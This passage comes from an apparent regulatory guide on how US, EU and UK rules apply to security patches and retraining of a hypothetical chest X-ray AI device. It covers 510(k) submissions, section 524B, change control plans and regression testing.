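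The same reasoning applies to the guards that Evtimov and colleagues suggested placing around a model to reject suspicious inputs. A guard does not change the model's parameters, but it is a safeguard. If the X-ray tool needs the guard to prevent serious harm, the manufacturer will likely have to submit it. If the existing safeguards are sufficient without it, a submission is less likely to be required, provided the guard rejects few genuine images.

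Most model updates probably reach the fourth question and need a new 510(k) because of it. In the example closest to a model update, a manufacturer improves an algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The change affects sensitivity and specificity, so it needs a new 510(k). Some other performance changes don't. A laboratory analyser that works 5% faster because it moves samples more efficiently doesn't need one, but an analyser that works 20% faster because the chemical reaction gets less time does, since its results could be less accurate.

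The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to whether a change needs a new review. A manufacturer that replaces its logo on every screen may have to alter many parts of the program, but the FDA considers that a submission is probably not needed. Changing the X-ray tool's threshold means editing one number, but in the earlier example it doubled the false alerts.

The FDA also discusses infrastructure and architecture changes, which occur beneath the clinical functions. Replacing a library is an infrastructure change, and moving to a different operating system is an architecture change. Neither automatically needs a new 510(k), but the manufacturer has to look for indirect effects, which are less likely if the developers divided the program into clearly separate parts. For the X-ray tool, installing a monthly patch for Windows Server 2019 is therefore a much smaller matter than moving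 to a newer Windows when support ends.

### Patching a library and retraining against an attack

The FDA opens its guidance with a principle that seems to contradict the first question in the flowchart. If a manufacturer intends a change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the change likely needs a new 510(k), whatever the answers to the other questions. The FDA's list of such intentions includes mitigating a known risk. Security patches do this, so a literal reader could conclude that they all need a submission.

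That reading would make the first question pointless. It would also conflict with the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already on sale, under which the agency will typically not need to review routine security patches in advance. A more sensible interpretation is that the principle covers changes meant to significantly affect how safely or effectively the device works in care. A Java patch makes the X-ray tool harder to attack but doesn't change how it reads images.

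It is less clear whether a fix needs a new 510(k) when the vulnerability could easily cause serious injury. The FDA does not count such a fix as a routine patch, so its 2016 statement about routine patches doesn't apply. The 2017 flowchart makes no distinction by severity. The fix probably needs no new 510(k) if clinical output stays the same, because US law requires manufacturers to fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, which would be hard if each fix had to wait for clearance. Still, the two guidances don't settle the point, and the manufacturer would do well to ask the FDA.

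A library patch usually needs no new regulatory submission. For example, one flaw in DCMTK lets an attacker crash the X-ray tool with malformed connection requests. The manufacturer copies the fix into the version of DCMTK it has already validated, runs the old and new versions of the tool on the same images, and compares the scores. If the scores are identical and the other tests find nothing unexpected, the manufacturer can record that no submission is needed and release the patch.

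Now suppose the fix is in the code that reads pixel values, and some scores change slightly. In a test on 1,000 images with a collapsed lung, the old version detects 900. The new version misses three of those but detects two others, for a total of 899. Because the change affects more than security, the manufacturer has to work through the remaining questions.

The FDA gives no figure for a significant loss of sensitivity. A drop of 0.001 would mean about one and a half more missed cases a year at the example hospital, which few people would call significant, but about 290 more across 200 hospitals of that size. The combined figure matters because every customer gets the same version of a locked model. The manufacturer should therefore choose an acceptable limit before it sees the results. If it can change the library without changing the scores, there is no loss of sensitivity to judge.

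Retraining the X-ray tool to resist adversarial examples also has a security purpose, but it almost certainly fails the second half of the first question because new parameters change the scores of ordinary images too. Retraining can also make the model less accurate on those images, as Gerhart and Iyangar found. The FDA's example of the heart-rhythm algorithm would then apply, because the model's sensitivity and specificity would have changed.

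The manufacturer's reason for retraining the model also points towards a submission. Someone could alter images to make the model miss collapsed lungs, which is a known risk to patients. If the retraining works, the model will produce different results on altered images, which is a change in clinical performance.

A retrained model probably needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has already authorised the change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The agency warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same. Retraining leaves the program code alone but replaces the numbers that produce every score, which seems closer to a rewrite than to a patch. A manufacturer could reasonably object that its retrained model performs almost the same on ordinary images and that most of the software is unchanged, and none of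 the FDA's examples involves an adversarial attack.

A new submission can take less time than the first. A manufacturer can use a Special 510(k) for some changes to its own device. The FDA intends to process these within 30 days, compared with 90 for an ordinary 510(k), according to the agency guidance reproduced by Innolitics. Neither figure includes the time the manufacturer needs to retrain the model, test it and prepare the documents.

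### Testing without a submission

The FDA treats every software modification as a design change, whether the manufacturer calls it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. Even if the manufacturer decides not to submit a change for the FDA's advance review, it must still check that the new version meets its specification, validate it, approve the change and document it. These duties now come from ISO 13485.

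When a manufacturer validates a security patch, the FDA expects it to confirm that the patch removes the vulnerability and doesn't create others, as well as to show that the tool still works. For the DCMTK fix, the testers would resend the malformed requests and check that memory use stays stable. They would also send other faulty requests, test whether the tool still accepts images from the PACS, and run the comparison of scores.

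FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends several further methods. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed or unexpected inputs. Software composition analysis identifies the components of the finished program, which can reveal a library missing from the SBOM. In penetration testing, specialists try to break in, and the report should state their expertise and how independent they were of the developers. The agency wants manufacturers to repeat security testing after release at intervals that match the risk, such as once a year.

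It therefore makes sense to release security patches and model updates separately. While a manufacturer waits for clearance of one change, the FDA allows it to release others that need no review, as long as it can implement them independently of the one under review. If the manufacturer of the X-ray tool puts a Java fix and a retrained model into version 3.3, hospitals can't get the fix until the model is cleared. If it releases the fix alone as version 3.2.1, hospitals can have it as soon as testing ends. The later 510(k) should still mention earlier changes that the original submission would have described.

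### Section 524B and the duty to issue patches

The US duty to offer patches comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, published as U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. Since 2023, a manufacturer that applies to sell a "cyber device" has had to:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how it will disclose them
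- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- make patches available on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" for known unacceptable vulnerabilities
- make patches available as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide an SBOM

A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA takes a broad view of what can connect to the internet. A USB or network port is enough, even if the manufacturer never intended it for internet use. The X-ray tool receives images over the hospital network, so it qualifies.

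Congress did not set the length of the regular cycle. The FDA expects manufacturers to justify the length they choose mainly by risk, and compares a connected thermometer with a surgical robot. Exploiting the thermometer would probably do less harm to its own patient than exploiting the robot would, but an attacker might use it to reach other devices. Similarly, a radiologist may correct the X-ray tool's mistakes, but the tool's server is connected to the PACS.

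The law requires manufacturers to make patches available, but it doesn't require hospitals to install them, and it doesn't exempt patches from the 510(k) rule. An ordinary patch needs no submission, so a manufacturer can easily comply with both the law and the rule. For a weakness in the model itself, the two duties can conflict, because the only complete fix may be a retrained model that the FDA has to clear. In the meantime, the manufacturer can recommend a compensating control, a safeguard placed around the product.

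According to the FDA's FAQ, a device whose submission predates section 524B becomes subject to it when the manufacturer makes a change that needs premarket review. If the X-ray tool had been cleared in 2021, a new 510(k) for a retrained model would bring the whole product under section 524B. This is good for security, but it could also give the manufacturer of an ageing product a reason to delay retraining.

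The FDA asks for fewer security documents when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. The manufacturer still has to provide an SBOM and, if it hasn't already done so, a vulnerability plan. Instead of the other documents, it can state whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities and whether it has corrected any since the last authorisation.

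Retraining for drift fits that example well, but retraining to counter an attack doesn't, because its purpose is to affect security. Even for drift, the example slightly understates the risk with machine learning, because poisoned data could enter a model during retraining without any change to the software's structure. The manufacturer should therefore document where the new images came from.

The FDA considers known security problems when it reviews a submission, whatever the change. It describes a hypothetical alarm system for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer can't provide adequate data, the agency would likely find the system not substantially equivalent to the earlier device. A submission for a well-tested retrained model could therefore fail because of an old weakness elsewhere in the product.

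The FDA's February 2026 security guidance differs little from the June 2025 version it replaced. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that the agency issued it through a procedure for minor policy changes and technical clarifications. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the agency replaced references to the old quality rules with references to the new ones. Manufacturers need to update their citations, but the reissue gives them no new reason to delay patches.

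### The 30-day and 60-day conditions

The FDA's 2016 guidance sorts vulnerabilities by risk to patients. The manufacturer estimates how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly that could hurt a patient, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. It then has to decide whether the risk is controlled, meaning acceptably low, or uncontrolled. The FDA wants one of these two answers even in borderline cases.

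Existing safeguards count in this assessment. The risk from the flaw that lets an attacker crash the X-ray tool is probably controlled if only the PACS can reach the tool and radiologists read every image promptly. But if the whole hospital network can reach the tool, and radiologists rely on its alerts to decide which images to read first, a crash could delay treatment for hours. The manufacturer may have customers with each setup, so it can't assume the safer one.

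For this decision, loss of confidential information does not count as patient harm, so the FDA would typically treat a patch that only protects patient records as routine, even if the breach it prevents would be serious in other ways. Privacy laws may still impose separate duties.

The distinction affects what the manufacturer must report. Arnold & Porter explain that under 21 CFR part 806, manufacturers generally have to notify the FDA in writing within 10 working days of correcting or removing a device to reduce a risk to health. Routine security patches are generally exempt, but a fix for an uncontrolled risk normally must be reported.

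The FDA does not intend to enforce that duty if the manufacturer acts quickly. According to National Law Review, the conditions include these:

- nobody knows of any serious injury or death associated with the vulnerability
- the manufacturer tells its customers about the vulnerability within 30 days of learning of it
- the manufacturer fixes the vulnerability within 60 days

The FDA also expects the manufacturer to take an active part in an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

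These periods are conditions for avoiding a report, though they are sometimes mistaken for general patching deadlines. They do not affect whether a fix needs a new 510(k). If the manufacturer of the X-ray tool needed an ordinary 510(k) for its fix, it should expect to file a report, because the FDA's 90-day review target is longer than the 60 days allowed. A Special 510(k) could fit, but only if the manufacturer developed and tested the fix in the 30 days not needed for FDA review.

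### Which US texts are binding

Manufacturers must follow statutes and regulations. The FDA's guidance documents describe its current thinking, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. In these documents, "should" means that something is recommended.

| Text | Binding? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes | Vulnerability plans, patches and SBOMs |
| 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) | Yes | Changes that need a new 510(k) |
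| 21 CFR part 820, with ISO 13485 | Yes | Testing, approval and records of changes |
| 21 CFR part 806 | Yes | Reports of corrections and removals |
| 2016 guidance on devices already on sale | No | Controlled and uncontrolled risk, and the 30- and 60-day conditions |
| 2017 guidance on software changes | No | The four questions |
| February 2026 cybersecurity guidance | No | Security testing and documents for submissions |

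So a manufacturer can legally depart from the flowchart, as long as it gets a new 510(k) for any changes that need one before selling the changed device. Most manufacturers will probably follow the flowchart anyway, since it is the clearest available indication of how the FDA would judge their decision.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a manufacturer planning a significant change goes to its notified body, the company that certified the product. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the procedure depends on the type of certificate. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve in advance any change that could affect safety and performance or the conditions of use. For most medium-risk devices, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines a sample of the technical files. The manufacturer must report planned substantial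 changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Notified bodies' contracts must also state how manufacturers report changes to a device's design or intended use, so the manufacturer of the X-ray tool would have to check its contract as well as the regulation.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national authorities, has published guidance on significant changes to older devices that are still sold under certificates issued before the current regulation. After a significant change, such a device needs a certificate under the current regulation. The guidance generally treats bug fixes and security updates as non-significant and a changed algorithm as significant. Although it doesn't formally cover newer devices, it is strong evidence against the claim that every patch needs re-certification. The MDCG's separate cybersecurity guidance covers a device's whole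 life, including how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities after sale. Neither document is legally binding.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A clinical model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It expressly covers data poisoning and adversarial examples, so it is more specific about attacks on models than the US statute.

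A Java patch that doesn't change the X-ray tool's output is very unlikely to meet that definition. Retraining the model to resist an attack could meet it, because retraining affects accuracy and resistance to attack, both of which Article 15 covers. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices yet, and the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation in December 2025, so manufacturers planning updates for later years should check both texts again.

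The United Kingdom has two systems. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Great Britain still uses 2002 regulations based on older EU directives, but it also accepts many devices with a CE mark. The manufacturer of a CE-marked tool would normally deal with its EU notified body. If the tool has the British UKCA mark instead, the manufacturer would submit a substantial change to a UK approved body, which has a similar role.

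### Five changes to the X-ray tool

The table shows how these rules apply to the invented X-ray tool. For this example, the tool has 510(k) clearance in the United States and a current EU certificate for a medium-risk device, and no regulator has authorised any of the changes in advance.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system patch, same scores | No new 510(k) likely; test and record | No new assessment likely; test and record |
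| Library patch that slightly alters scores | Depends on the effect; work through all four questions | Depends on the effect; report it if the contract requires |
| New threshold | New 510(k) likely | Report to the notified body; assessment likely |
| Retraining for drift | New 510(k) likely | Report to the notified body; assessment likely |
| Retraining against an attack | New 510(k) probable, despite the security purpose | Report to the notified body; assessment likely |

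The first row assumes that the manufacturer has compared the scores before and after the patch. If the product is software only, the hospital may own the operating system. The hospital would still need the manufacturer to confirm that the patch works with the tool, but that confirmation doesn't require an FDA submission.

The threshold row has an exception for cleared products that let hospitals choose a threshold within a validated range. A hospital that moves the threshold within that range is using the product as designed. Suppose the range runs from 0.55 to 0.70. Moving the threshold from 0.62 to 0.58 would need a clinical decision and a note in the change diary, but no new 510(k). Moving it to 0.50 would be outside the validated use, and the hospital could become responsible for the result as a remanufacturer.

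The last two rows lead to the same answer for different reasons. Retraining for drift is meant to restore performance, but nobody knows how the new parameters behave until someone tests them. Because retraining against an attack is meant to add a property that the cleared version didn't have, its submission probably needs more new evidence, including tests on altered images.

### Models that no regulator has reviewed

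These procedures are for products that a regulator or notified body has already assessed. Many risk scores and note-drafting tools have never been assessed, though some may still legally be devices. In 2016, the US Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, provided that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the X-ray tool.

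If a product is not a device, its vendor has no 510(k) to update, and section 524B does not require the vendor to supply patches or an SBOM. The 2017 flowchart doesn't apply to such products, or to device software for which the FDA has announced that it won't enforce the usual requirements. The FDA extends its security recommendations to devices that don't need a premarket submission, but section 524B applies only when a manufacturer makes a submission.

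An unreviewed model is easier to fix because the vendor can release a retrained version the same day, but it is also easier to make worse. The vendor of a note-drafting tool could replace the underlying language model overnight, and clinicians might notice only that the notes read differently. In a reviewed device, replacing the model would be a change to the core algorithm.

In the EU, a hospital that builds a device for its own patients can use it without a CE mark under certain conditions, but the device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also document the device and review experience from its use. A hospital that retrains its own sepsis model therefore takes on much of the work that a manufacturer would otherwise do.

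A hospital can use the FDA's four questions as an internal procedure for any unreviewed model. The IT department could approve a change that only improves security and leaves test outputs identical. A change to the threshold, the parameters or the underlying language model would go to a clinical committee, which would compare the new version with the last one it approved. This works only if the hospital knows about the change in time, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of every model update, name the new version, and keep the old one available until the hospital has finished testing.

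## Getting future changes authorised in advance

A retrained model usually needs a new 510(k), even when the manufacturer retrained it to remove a security weakness. The manufacturer can seek authorisation in advance by including a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the submission for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later release those changes without another submission.

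A plan saves only the time that a submission and its review would take, because the manufacturer still has to collect the data, retrain the model and run every test. An ordinary security patch rarely needs a submission, so it doesn't need a plan.

### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

The FDA proposed such plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the agency has cleared, and a parallel rule covers devices with premarket approval. The FDA can attach conditions, such as performance requirements for the changed device or a duty to give notice if it doesn't work as intended.

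FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details specifically for AI devices. The agency issued it in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. The 2025 version has the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists them as a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

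### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will get the same version.

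The agency is willing to consider automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals. Manual updates that are the same at every hospital are more secure, because a model that retrains itself at each hospital stays exposed to data poisoning.

The modification protocol is the longest part, and it has four components:

- **Data management:** where new images will come from, how the manufacturer will establish the correct diagnosis, and how it will keep the test images away from the developers. The FDA also asks what would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, which is a question about data poisoning.
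- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining. The trigger could be drift or a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original one as well as with the latest, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.
- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will release the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA asks about cybersecurity checks here, and about any plan to return to the previous version.

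In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then explains how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. Suppose the plan for the X-ray tool allows retraining for new scanners and retraining against attacks. Each change could pass its own tests, but retraining against attacks could undo the retraining for new scanners if the manufacturer used only images from old scanners.

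### Which changes are suitable

The FDA lists three types of change that may be suitable for advance authorisation. A manufacturer can improve performance by retraining on new data of the same kind. It can make the device work with new equipment or software, such as another make of scanner or an updated operating system. It can also adapt the device to a particular group of patients within the population for which the agency authorised it.

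The second type could help with legacy systems. If moving the X-ray tool from Windows Server 2019 to a newer version would require a submission, the manufacturer could include the move in its plan. Hospitals would then not have to run an unsupported operating system while waiting for clearance.

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use, and normally also within its indications for use, which specify the patients and conditions it is for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which closely resembles the X-ray tool, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, and the plan allows the manufacturer to raise its sensitivity and extend it to more X-ray machines. The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the software to find collapsed lungs as well. The software does this with the same sensitivity and specificity, but the manufacturer needs a new submission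 because the new function wasn't in the plan.

The manufacturer also has to follow its own protocol. In another of the agency's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. This deviation alone requires a new submission.

### When an update fails its own test

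If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release that version under the plan. It can test again only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong test files. Releasing the failed version anyway would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that nobody may sell. The FDA could then ask a court to stop sales or have the products seized.

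The manufacturer could still submit the failed version for ordinary review and argue that its benefits outweigh the lower score. A plan therefore doesn't rule out such a trade-off, but the manufacturer can't make it without review.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on a locked test set of patients who were not in the training data. The protocol also required checking that the new version was not inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients.

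### A sample entry for the X-ray tool

An entry for retraining the X-ray tool against altered images could look like this. A real one would be much longer and specify the statistical tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | New parameters and, if necessary, a new alert threshold; same architecture, type of image and intended use |
| Trigger | A new method of altering images, by no more than 0.02 per pixel, lowers the current version's sensitivity below 0.50 in the manufacturer's tests |
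| Training data | Original and altered X-rays from at least ten hospitals; two people approve every addition |
| Fixed test set | 5,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5,000 without, from five other hospitals; developers have no access |
| Altered test images | The same 10,000 X-rays, altered to fool the new version, using the methods listed in the plan and the one that triggered retraining |
| Minimum on unaltered images | Sensitivity 0.89 and specificity 0.89 |
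| Minimum on altered images | Sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.70 for every method |
| Subgroup checks | By age, sex, scanner make and patient position (standing or in bed); sensitivity on unaltered images no more than 0.03 below the previous version's |
| If any check fails | Record the failure and don't release |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version within 24 hours if the update causes unexpected missed cases |
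| Notice to users | Two weeks before release: version number, release date and test results, including any loss of performance |

The test set stays the same, but the manufacturer has to calculate new alterations to its images for each version. Altered images that fooled the old version may not fool the new one, even if the new one is just as easy to attack. Reusing the old alterations would therefore make the new version look safer than it is.

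The minimum for unaltered images matters most. A fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.89 would add about 15 missed cases a year at the example hospital, whether or not anyone attacked it. Suppose the old version misses every collapsed lung on an altered image and the new version catches 70% of them. The retraining would then prevent as many misses as it caused only if the hospital faced about 21 such attacks a year. Nobody has documented such an attack on a hospital, so a manufacturer should be reluctant to accept any loss on ordinary images. The new version would fail with a loss as large as the 12% that Gerhart and Iyangar reported.

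Rolling back to the previous version also brings back the weakness, so the hospital would need some other protection until the manufacturer had a better update.

The FDA might not accept this entry. The agency favours retraining on new data with the same type and range of input. An altered X-ray has the same format as an ordinary one, but no scanner produced the alteration. None of the agency's examples involves an attack. But the change is meant to make the device safer, the manufacturer can test it, and the FDA says its list of suitable changes is not complete. The manufacturer could ask for feedback through the FDA's Q-Submission Program before submitting the plan.

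### Planning for an unknown attack

A manufacturer has to specify its changes to the model in advance, but it can't know what the next attack will be. The sample entry covers attacks that make small changes across an image, but the manufacturer would have to add a separate entry, with its own tests, for attacks that use a visible patch. If it instead wrote that it will "retrain the model as needed to counter new threats", the entry would cover every attack, but the FDA would probably refuse it because the agency could not judge beforehand whether the results would be safe.

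One answer is to specify the tests in advance without specifying which attacks might prompt retraining. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific so that it can check whether the planned tests would catch an unsafe one. If the retrained tool must reach the same scores on the same unaltered images every time, it matters less which attack prompted the retraining. The FDA partly supports this argument, since it accepts that more comprehensive testing could justify a broader set of changes.

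Some authorised plans are already broad about how the manufacturer may change a model. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, describe two of them:

- Clarius OB AI measures a fetus on ultrasound images. Its manufacturer may change the model's architecture, its training methods and the processing of its results, and may adapt it to newer versions of the company's scanner. It has to compare the original and changed models in clinical testing.
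- SleepStageML sorts recordings of brain activity into stages of sleep. Its manufacturer may retrain it with a different architecture, and may change how the software processes signals, turns the model's output into sleep stages and rejects poor recordings. Each change has its own acceptance criteria.

Both companies committed to tests but kept considerable freedom over the method. A plan for retraining a model to resist attacks could do the same, and could be narrower than either company's plan because the architecture would stay the same.

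The argument is convincing for unaltered images, because the tool's task of finding collapsed lungs stays the same whatever attackers do, but it is weaker for altered images. If the manufacturer settled the test's list of attack methods today, a later version could pass every test and remain open to the attack that had prompted the retraining. The sample entry avoids this by adding each new method to the test and never removing an old one, so the test can only become harder. The FDA's guidance doesn't discuss this kind of rule, so the manufacturer would have to ask whether using it counts as following the plan or changing it.

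A plan is therefore most useful against variations on known attacks. A new kind of attack may require a test that nobody has designed yet, or a different type of fix, and the manufacturer would then probably need to make an ordinary submission. Even when the plan applies, retraining and testing could take months, so the plan can't protect a hospital in the first days after someone discloses an attack.

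### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) that 43 (5.4%) had a plan.

The number of AI devices with a plan is growing from a low base. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 by the end of 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found 34 in radiology alone, 22 of them cleared in 2025, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable. For 9 of the 34, the study's reviewers had to resolve disagreements between the FDA's public database and its device summaries, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the database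 alone to find out whether a product has a plan.

Most of the changes in the radiology plans concerned retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. The preprint's abstract doesn't mention retraining for security, and neither of the two plans that Carvalho and colleagues describe includes it. Plans that cover it may still exist, since a manufacturer could have included it under a general heading such as algorithm improvement, but a manufacturer who wants to write one has no obvious public model to copy.

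Public summaries also leave out much of what a hospital would want to know. According to Eglovitch, 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues studied reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The radiology reviewers found no summary that stated how much drift would trigger retraining. A hospital can and should ask the manufacturer for these details, because an update under a plan can change the tool's sensitivity without a new FDA review.

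It isn't clear why so few devices have plans. Carvalho and colleagues point to the cost of writing a plan and monitoring the device afterwards, which may be too high for small companies. Dabek and colleagues concluded that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally get a plan authorised, and that the barriers are still unknown. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models.

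### Adding a plan to a device already on sale

The FDA authorises a plan only as part of a decision about the device, so a manufacturer can't add one to an existing device just by sending the agency a document. The agency has to find that the device would remain safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predecessor, with each of the planned changes. For a 510(k) device, it treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so adding a plan changes the device itself. The requirement is reasonable because the plan replaces reviews that the law would otherwise require, and without a submission nobody at the FDA would have examined the changes.

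To create a plan for the X-ray tool, the manufacturer would need a traditional or abbreviated 510(k). The FDA doesn't list the faster Special 510(k) as an option for this, though it may allow one for modifying an existing plan. Modifying a plan generally requires a submission too, so the manufacturer should expect to need one if it later wants to raise the limit in the sample entry from 0.02 to 0.04 per pixel.

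The best time to add a plan is therefore when the device needs a submission anyway. If the manufacturer has to submit a version of the X-ray tool retrained for drift, it can include a plan for later retraining against attacks. Including the plan needn't prevent clearance, because the FDA may authorise the device without it if the manufacturer withdraws the plan. As with any new submission, an older device would also become subject to section 524B.

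### The European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has a similar but less detailed provision. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The exemption is worded for systems that continue to learn after sale. Planned updates to a locked model should also be exempt, because Article 3(23) excludes changes planned in the first assessment from the definition of a substantial modification.

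*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. Carvalho and colleagues also find it unclear which changes count as substantial, and note that the European Commission is supposed to issue guidelines on this. A manufacturer that sells in both markets could reasonably write its plan to the FDA's standard and include it in its European documents, but a notified body might not accept it.

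The exception is also of little immediate use. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices until August 2028, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). Until then, the law that matters is the device regulation, which has no equivalent scheme. The Commission proposed adding one in December 2025. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for Philips, welcome the proposal but object that it covers only changes a manufacturer can anticipate. They add that experience in the US shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Both problems would apply to retraining a model against an unknown attack.

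The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, jointly published five principles for predetermined change control plans in 2023, as Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reports. Plans should be limited to specific changes, rest on evidence and an assessment of risk, be transparent to users, and cover the device's whole life. The principles don't authorise any changes, and a plan that the FDA has cleared has no legal force in Canada or the UK. Great Britain's 2002 regulations predate such plans, so a manufacturer with a UKCA mark should ask its approved body before relying on one.

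## Testing an update and releasing it in stages

A manufacturer has to test an update before releasing it, whether a regulator reviews the update, has authorised it in advance or never sees it. Most manufacturers seem to have little practice with retrained models. Wu and colleagues reviewed FDA records of 416 AI devices up to July 2023 and found that 101 had been updated at least once. The records included reports of retraining on new data for only six of those, and the amount of data used was missing for three of the six.

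Most updates extended what a product could do. Manufacturers added a prediction task to 55 devices, such as detecting fractures in ankles and elbows with a tool that previously detected them only in wrists. They added a new type of input to 21 devices and made changes unrelated to the model, such as a new screen layout, to 37. Some devices fall into more than one group. Updates came a median of 17 months after the previous authorisation. Wu and colleagues suspect that manufacturers have a stronger financial reason to add features they can advertise than to retrain the models they already sell.

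Wu and colleagues identified updates by looking for new submissions in which a manufacturer cited its own earlier device. Their counts therefore leave out changes that needed no submission, which include nearly all security patches. The number of retrained models is probably also higher than six, because manufacturers didn't explain the changes they made to the models in 22 devices.

### Retraining for a new hospital

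In the same study, Wu and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, one for each of three US hospitals in Maryland, California and Boston. They then retrained each model separately on 5,000 images from each of the other two hospitals. In all six pairings, the retrained model did better at the new hospital and worse at the old one, with an average AUROC gain of 0.075 and an average loss of 0.176. For example, after retraining on Boston images, the Maryland model's AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 in Boston but fell from 0.835 to 0.691 in Maryland.

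A manufacturer that tested this model only on Boston images would have called the update a great success. The loss in Maryland is an example of what Feng and colleagues call "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new data overwrites what the model had learned from the old. The experiment probably overstates the loss a careful manufacturer would see, because Wu and colleagues retrained the model only on the new hospital's images. Mixing in old images should help, though a model trained on everything ever collected may adapt too little to a real change.

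Wu and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider allowing a separate version for each site. This could well improve accuracy, but every version would need its own test images, and a manufacturer with 200 customers would have to check each security patch against all of them. For a product like the X-ray tool, a single version tested on images from many hospitals seems more practical.

### Replaying stored cases after a security patch

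A security patch for a locked model is fairly easy to test. The manufacturer runs the old and new versions on the same stored images and compares their scores, which is called regression testing. The images don't need confirmed diagnoses, because the old version's scores serve as the standard.

For the X-ray tool, the stored set should include:

- images from every make of scanner that the tool supports
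- images that scored just above or below the threshold of 0.62, where a tiny change adds or removes an alert
- damaged or oddly formatted files, which the tool should reject in the same way as before
- a burst of images sent at once, to check that the patched version isn't slower

If testers replay 3,000 ordinary images and no alert changes, the true rate of changed alerts could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At 200 images a day, that would be one changed alert every five days. The testers should therefore compare the scores as well as the alerts. If all 3,000 scores are identical, any remaining fault probably involves files unlike any in the set.

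Scores may not match exactly even without a fault, because some processors add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the last decimal places. The manufacturer can measure this variation by running the old version twice. Before testing the patch, it should decide how much difference to tolerate.

A hospital with a spare server can run its own replay. One week of its images gives 1,400 cases, including about 28 collapsed lungs, and the replay would also show whether the patched version still works with the hospital's PACS.

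### How many cases a model update needs

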